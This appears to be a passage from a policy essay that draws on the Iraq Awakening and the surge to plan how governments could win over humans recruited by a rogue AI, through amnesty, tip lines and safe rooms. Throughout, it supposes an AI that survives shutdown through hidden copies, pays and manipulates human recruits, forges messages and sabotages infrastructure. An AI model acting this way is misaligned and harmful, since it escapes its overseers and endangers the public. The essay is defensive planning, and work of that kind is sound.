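| Hamza Brigade, spring 2005 | It asked for American help and got little. AQI had driven it out of its home town by September. |
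| Desert Protectors, autumn 2005 | It supplied perhaps 1,000 recruits, but about a third resigned when told to serve away from home. |
| Anbar People's Council, late 2005 | A bomb killed 70 people at a recruitment drive. Within about two months, AQI had killed almost half of the founding elders. |

The tribes had good reasons to leave AQI throughout these years, since it was brutal and had taken over some of their smuggling income. But in at least three of the four cases, they lacked protection from its revenge. The Desert Protectors complained instead that the Americans had changed the terms.

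The attempt that succeeded began when Sheikh Sattar Albu Risha offered to help American forces in the city of Ramadi in return for protection. The local commander, Colonel Sean MacFarland, was already using methods that the army would soon adopt across Iraq. In January 2007, President George W. Bush announced the "surge" of roughly 30,000 more soldiers and put General David Petraeus in command. Petraeus moved troops from large bases into small ones among the population and had them patrol on foot. A bomb killed Sattar later that year, but by then his movement could survive without him.

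### Whether the surge or the change of sides reduced violence

Civilian deaths in Iraq fell from more than 1,700 in May 2007 to about 500 that December. Supporters of the surge credited the extra troops and new tactics, while others credited the Awakening. A third explanation was that Sunni and Shia militias had finished driving each other out of mixed neighbourhoods.

Biddle and colleagues compared these explanations using military records of 193,264 violent incidents and interviews with 70 coalition officers. They rejected the theory about mixed neighbourhoods because much of the violence was in Anbar, which was almost entirely Sunni. In Baghdad, Shia militias that had cleared a mixed area went on to attack neighbouring Sunni areas, and they still had plenty of targets when the violence fell.

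To separate the other two explanations, the researchers looked at when the Sons of Iraq started work in each of 38 areas. Violence should already have been falling quickly by then if the surge was enough by itself, and the fall should have sped up afterwards if the surge needed their help. Measured as a percentage of each area's worst month, violence fell by an average of 2.5 percentage points a month in the three months before the Sons of Iraq started, and by 5.8 points a month in the three months after. In a straight line, violence would take 40 months to fall from its peak to zero at the slower rate and about 17 at the faster one, while the extra troops were due to stay for only about a year.

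The researchers conclude that the surge and the Awakening were both necessary. Former insurgents knew who the remaining fighters were and where they kept their bombs, and American troops kept these informants alive long enough for the information to be used. As more insurgents changed sides, the rest became easier to find and had more reason to seek a deal.

This is plausible, and the four earlier failures are good evidence that protection mattered. The evidence that the Sons of Iraq sped up the fall in violence is weaker. In 14 of the 38 areas, violence did not fall faster after they started. The starting dates were not random, so tribes may have joined where AQI was already losing. All the interviews were with coalition officers, who could only report the tribesmen's reasons second-hand.

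The timing is also in dispute. In *Revisiting the 2007 Surge in Iraq*, Minkov and Tikuisis re-examined the incident records and found that violence had generally peaked before the surge. They think that several other developments contributed to the earlier decline, and that it is hard to say which mattered most. If they are right, the surge deserves less credit, though it may still have protected people who had changed sides.

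### After the Americans stopped paying

In late 2008, the Iraqi government began to take over paying the Sons of Iraq. It promised to take a fifth of the men into the army and police and to find civilian work for the others. Pay often came late and jobs came slowly. The authorities arrested some of the movement's leaders, and AQI kept murdering others.

War did not return as soon as the government took over the payroll. Civilian deaths averaged about 200 a month from June 2008 to June 2011. But in 2014, AQI's successor, Islamic State, captured Fallujah and then Mosul. American troops had left by then, civil war in Syria had given the group a base, and many Sunnis had other grievances against the government, so the broken promises were at most one cause. Still, they left the government with fewer Sunni allies who had reason to trust it.

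A government could make the same mistake with an AI's recruits. Once engineers had shut down the servers, the finance ministry might see no reason to keep paying a courier's rent. If a hidden copy of the AI started up two years later, the courier would be an obvious person for it to contact, and would have reason to distrust any new promise from the government.

### Which conditions would hold for an AI's recruits

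In both Malaya and Iraq, people who changed sides faced a real risk of capture or death if they stayed. An AI's recruits might face very little risk. Police could raise it quickly where recruits had left payment records or handled the same parcel, but the loop that helped in Iraq would be weaker. A former AQI member could identify a whole cell, whereas the cleaner may have had contact only through a chat window and be unable to identify anyone.

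A safe exit should be easier to provide than it was in Anbar. AQI had gunmen in the same towns as the tribes, while an AI might have to hire a stranger to hurt anybody. Most recruits would also return to ordinary life and would not need to fight their former side. That is an advantage, because governments that arm defectors often regret it. Good Authority describes former insurgents in Kashmir and Sri Lanka who joined the state's side, committed terrible abuses and escaped punishment.

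The hardest condition to reproduce is a grievance against the insurgents. The tribes had lost relatives and income to AQI before they approached the Americans. Good Authority argues that killings among insurgents often push one faction towards the state, and that governments usually exploit such quarrels only after they start, because learning who dislikes whom takes years of trial and error. An AI that paid on time and kept its recruits apart might give them nothing to quarrel about. They could still come to resent it after discovering what they had taken part in, for example when the technician learned that the device had cut off a hospital's water. The incumbent can't create this resentment at will, but it can prepare an offer in advance for recruits who come to feel it.

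Governments also needed patience, because most of those that won had been losing at some stage. The insurgents had the upper hand at the end of 32 of the 58 earlier phases of those wars. An official who ended an amnesty after a month because only two recruits had used it might be giving up too soon, but in an AI crisis there may not be time to wait longer.

### When there are only days

The median insurgency in RAND's study lasted almost ten years, and those the government won lasted 11. Even after a government had achieved a good balance of practices, the median war went on for another 69 months. A two-week AI crisis would last less than 1% of that time. In the Robot Insurgency exercise, the discovery that AI agents had carried out the cyberattack came just a week after it.

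The comparison with insurgencies exaggerates how long the problem might last. Insurgencies last for years partly because the government has to win over thousands of people in hundreds of places. The AI at the water company has three recruits, and one of them could go to the police this evening. But even with so few people, it takes more than a few days for a prosecutor to build a reputation for keeping promises or for a court to try the cleaner.

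The table gives a rough guide to what each method could do at different speeds. The entries are inferences, since nobody has tried these methods on an AI's recruits.

| Method | In the first few days | Over several months |
|---|---|---|
| Selective punishment | Arrests could stop a plot, but news of them would reach few other recruits in time. | Published convictions could deter people. |
| Amnesty | It could work if the law and the safe places already existed. | Each kept promise would make the next easier to believe. |
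| Leniency | It would be most useful with a suspect already in custody. | Confessions could lead to further suspects. |
| Reward for information | It could bring in tips about visible things, such as a strange box. | Checking could improve, but the AI would also get better at false tips. |
| Induced distrust | It could put recruits in danger before anyone could protect them. | Genuine messages from several recruits could expose the AI's lies. |

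The AI would generally have the advantage of speed. It could message every recruit within seconds of a government announcement, while the government might still be waiting for legal advice on its next step. The Anbar People's Council formed after months of growing anger, and AQI destroyed it within weeks. A frightened government would also be tempted to use the quickest measures, such as mass arrests or freezing thousands of accounts, which tend to be the least selective.

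The incumbent would have more time if it acted before the open crisis. An AI might spend months finding a cleaner with the right pass and gaining the cleaner's trust through small errands. Tip lines, warnings to errand workers and immunity for early reports could all work during that period, even though nobody yet knew an emergency was coming.

### What governments could prepare in advance

A parliament could pass an immunity law now that would take effect only if a court or a senior official declared that a rogue AI was recruiting people in the country. The law would need to name the crimes it excluded and bind every prosecutor. Other governments could agree in advance to honour it.

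The date of the declaration could also be the cut-off for immunity. Nobody could know that date in advance, so it would be risky to take the AI's money and plan to confess later. Before the declaration, a narrower rule could protect people who reported a job in time to prevent the harm.

Recruits would also need a way to recognise a real offer. The rule that they can accept one only in person would work best if people had learned it long before the crisis. An AI could forge a message announcing a new procedure, but it could not change printed cards that had hung in a million kitchens for a year. The card could state the rule and list the places that take confidential reports. Staff at those places would need paper forms, a list of lawyers and some practice. Inspectors could test them by sending in actors who claim that a chatbot has paid them to deliver a box.

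Protection takes the most money. Suppose 30 recruits a day came forward in one region and each needed a safe room for a week. The region would need 210 rooms (30 × 7). With only 40, it would run out on the second day. If officials could establish that only a third faced a physical threat, 70 rooms would be enough, and the others could go home with a contact number and perhaps a new phone. Hotels and military barracks could provide the rooms if the government signed contracts beforehand, kept the guest lists on paper and stored enough cash to pay for meals when bank systems were down.

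A government could use these preparations before an AI goes rogue. Criminal gangs and the Russian services that recruit teenagers on Telegram already hire strangers online, and their recruits need much the same lawyer, counter and safe room. If the government used the system for them first, it would find out which parts failed. When it later made an offer to an AI's recruits, it could also name people, with their permission, for whom it had already kept its promises.
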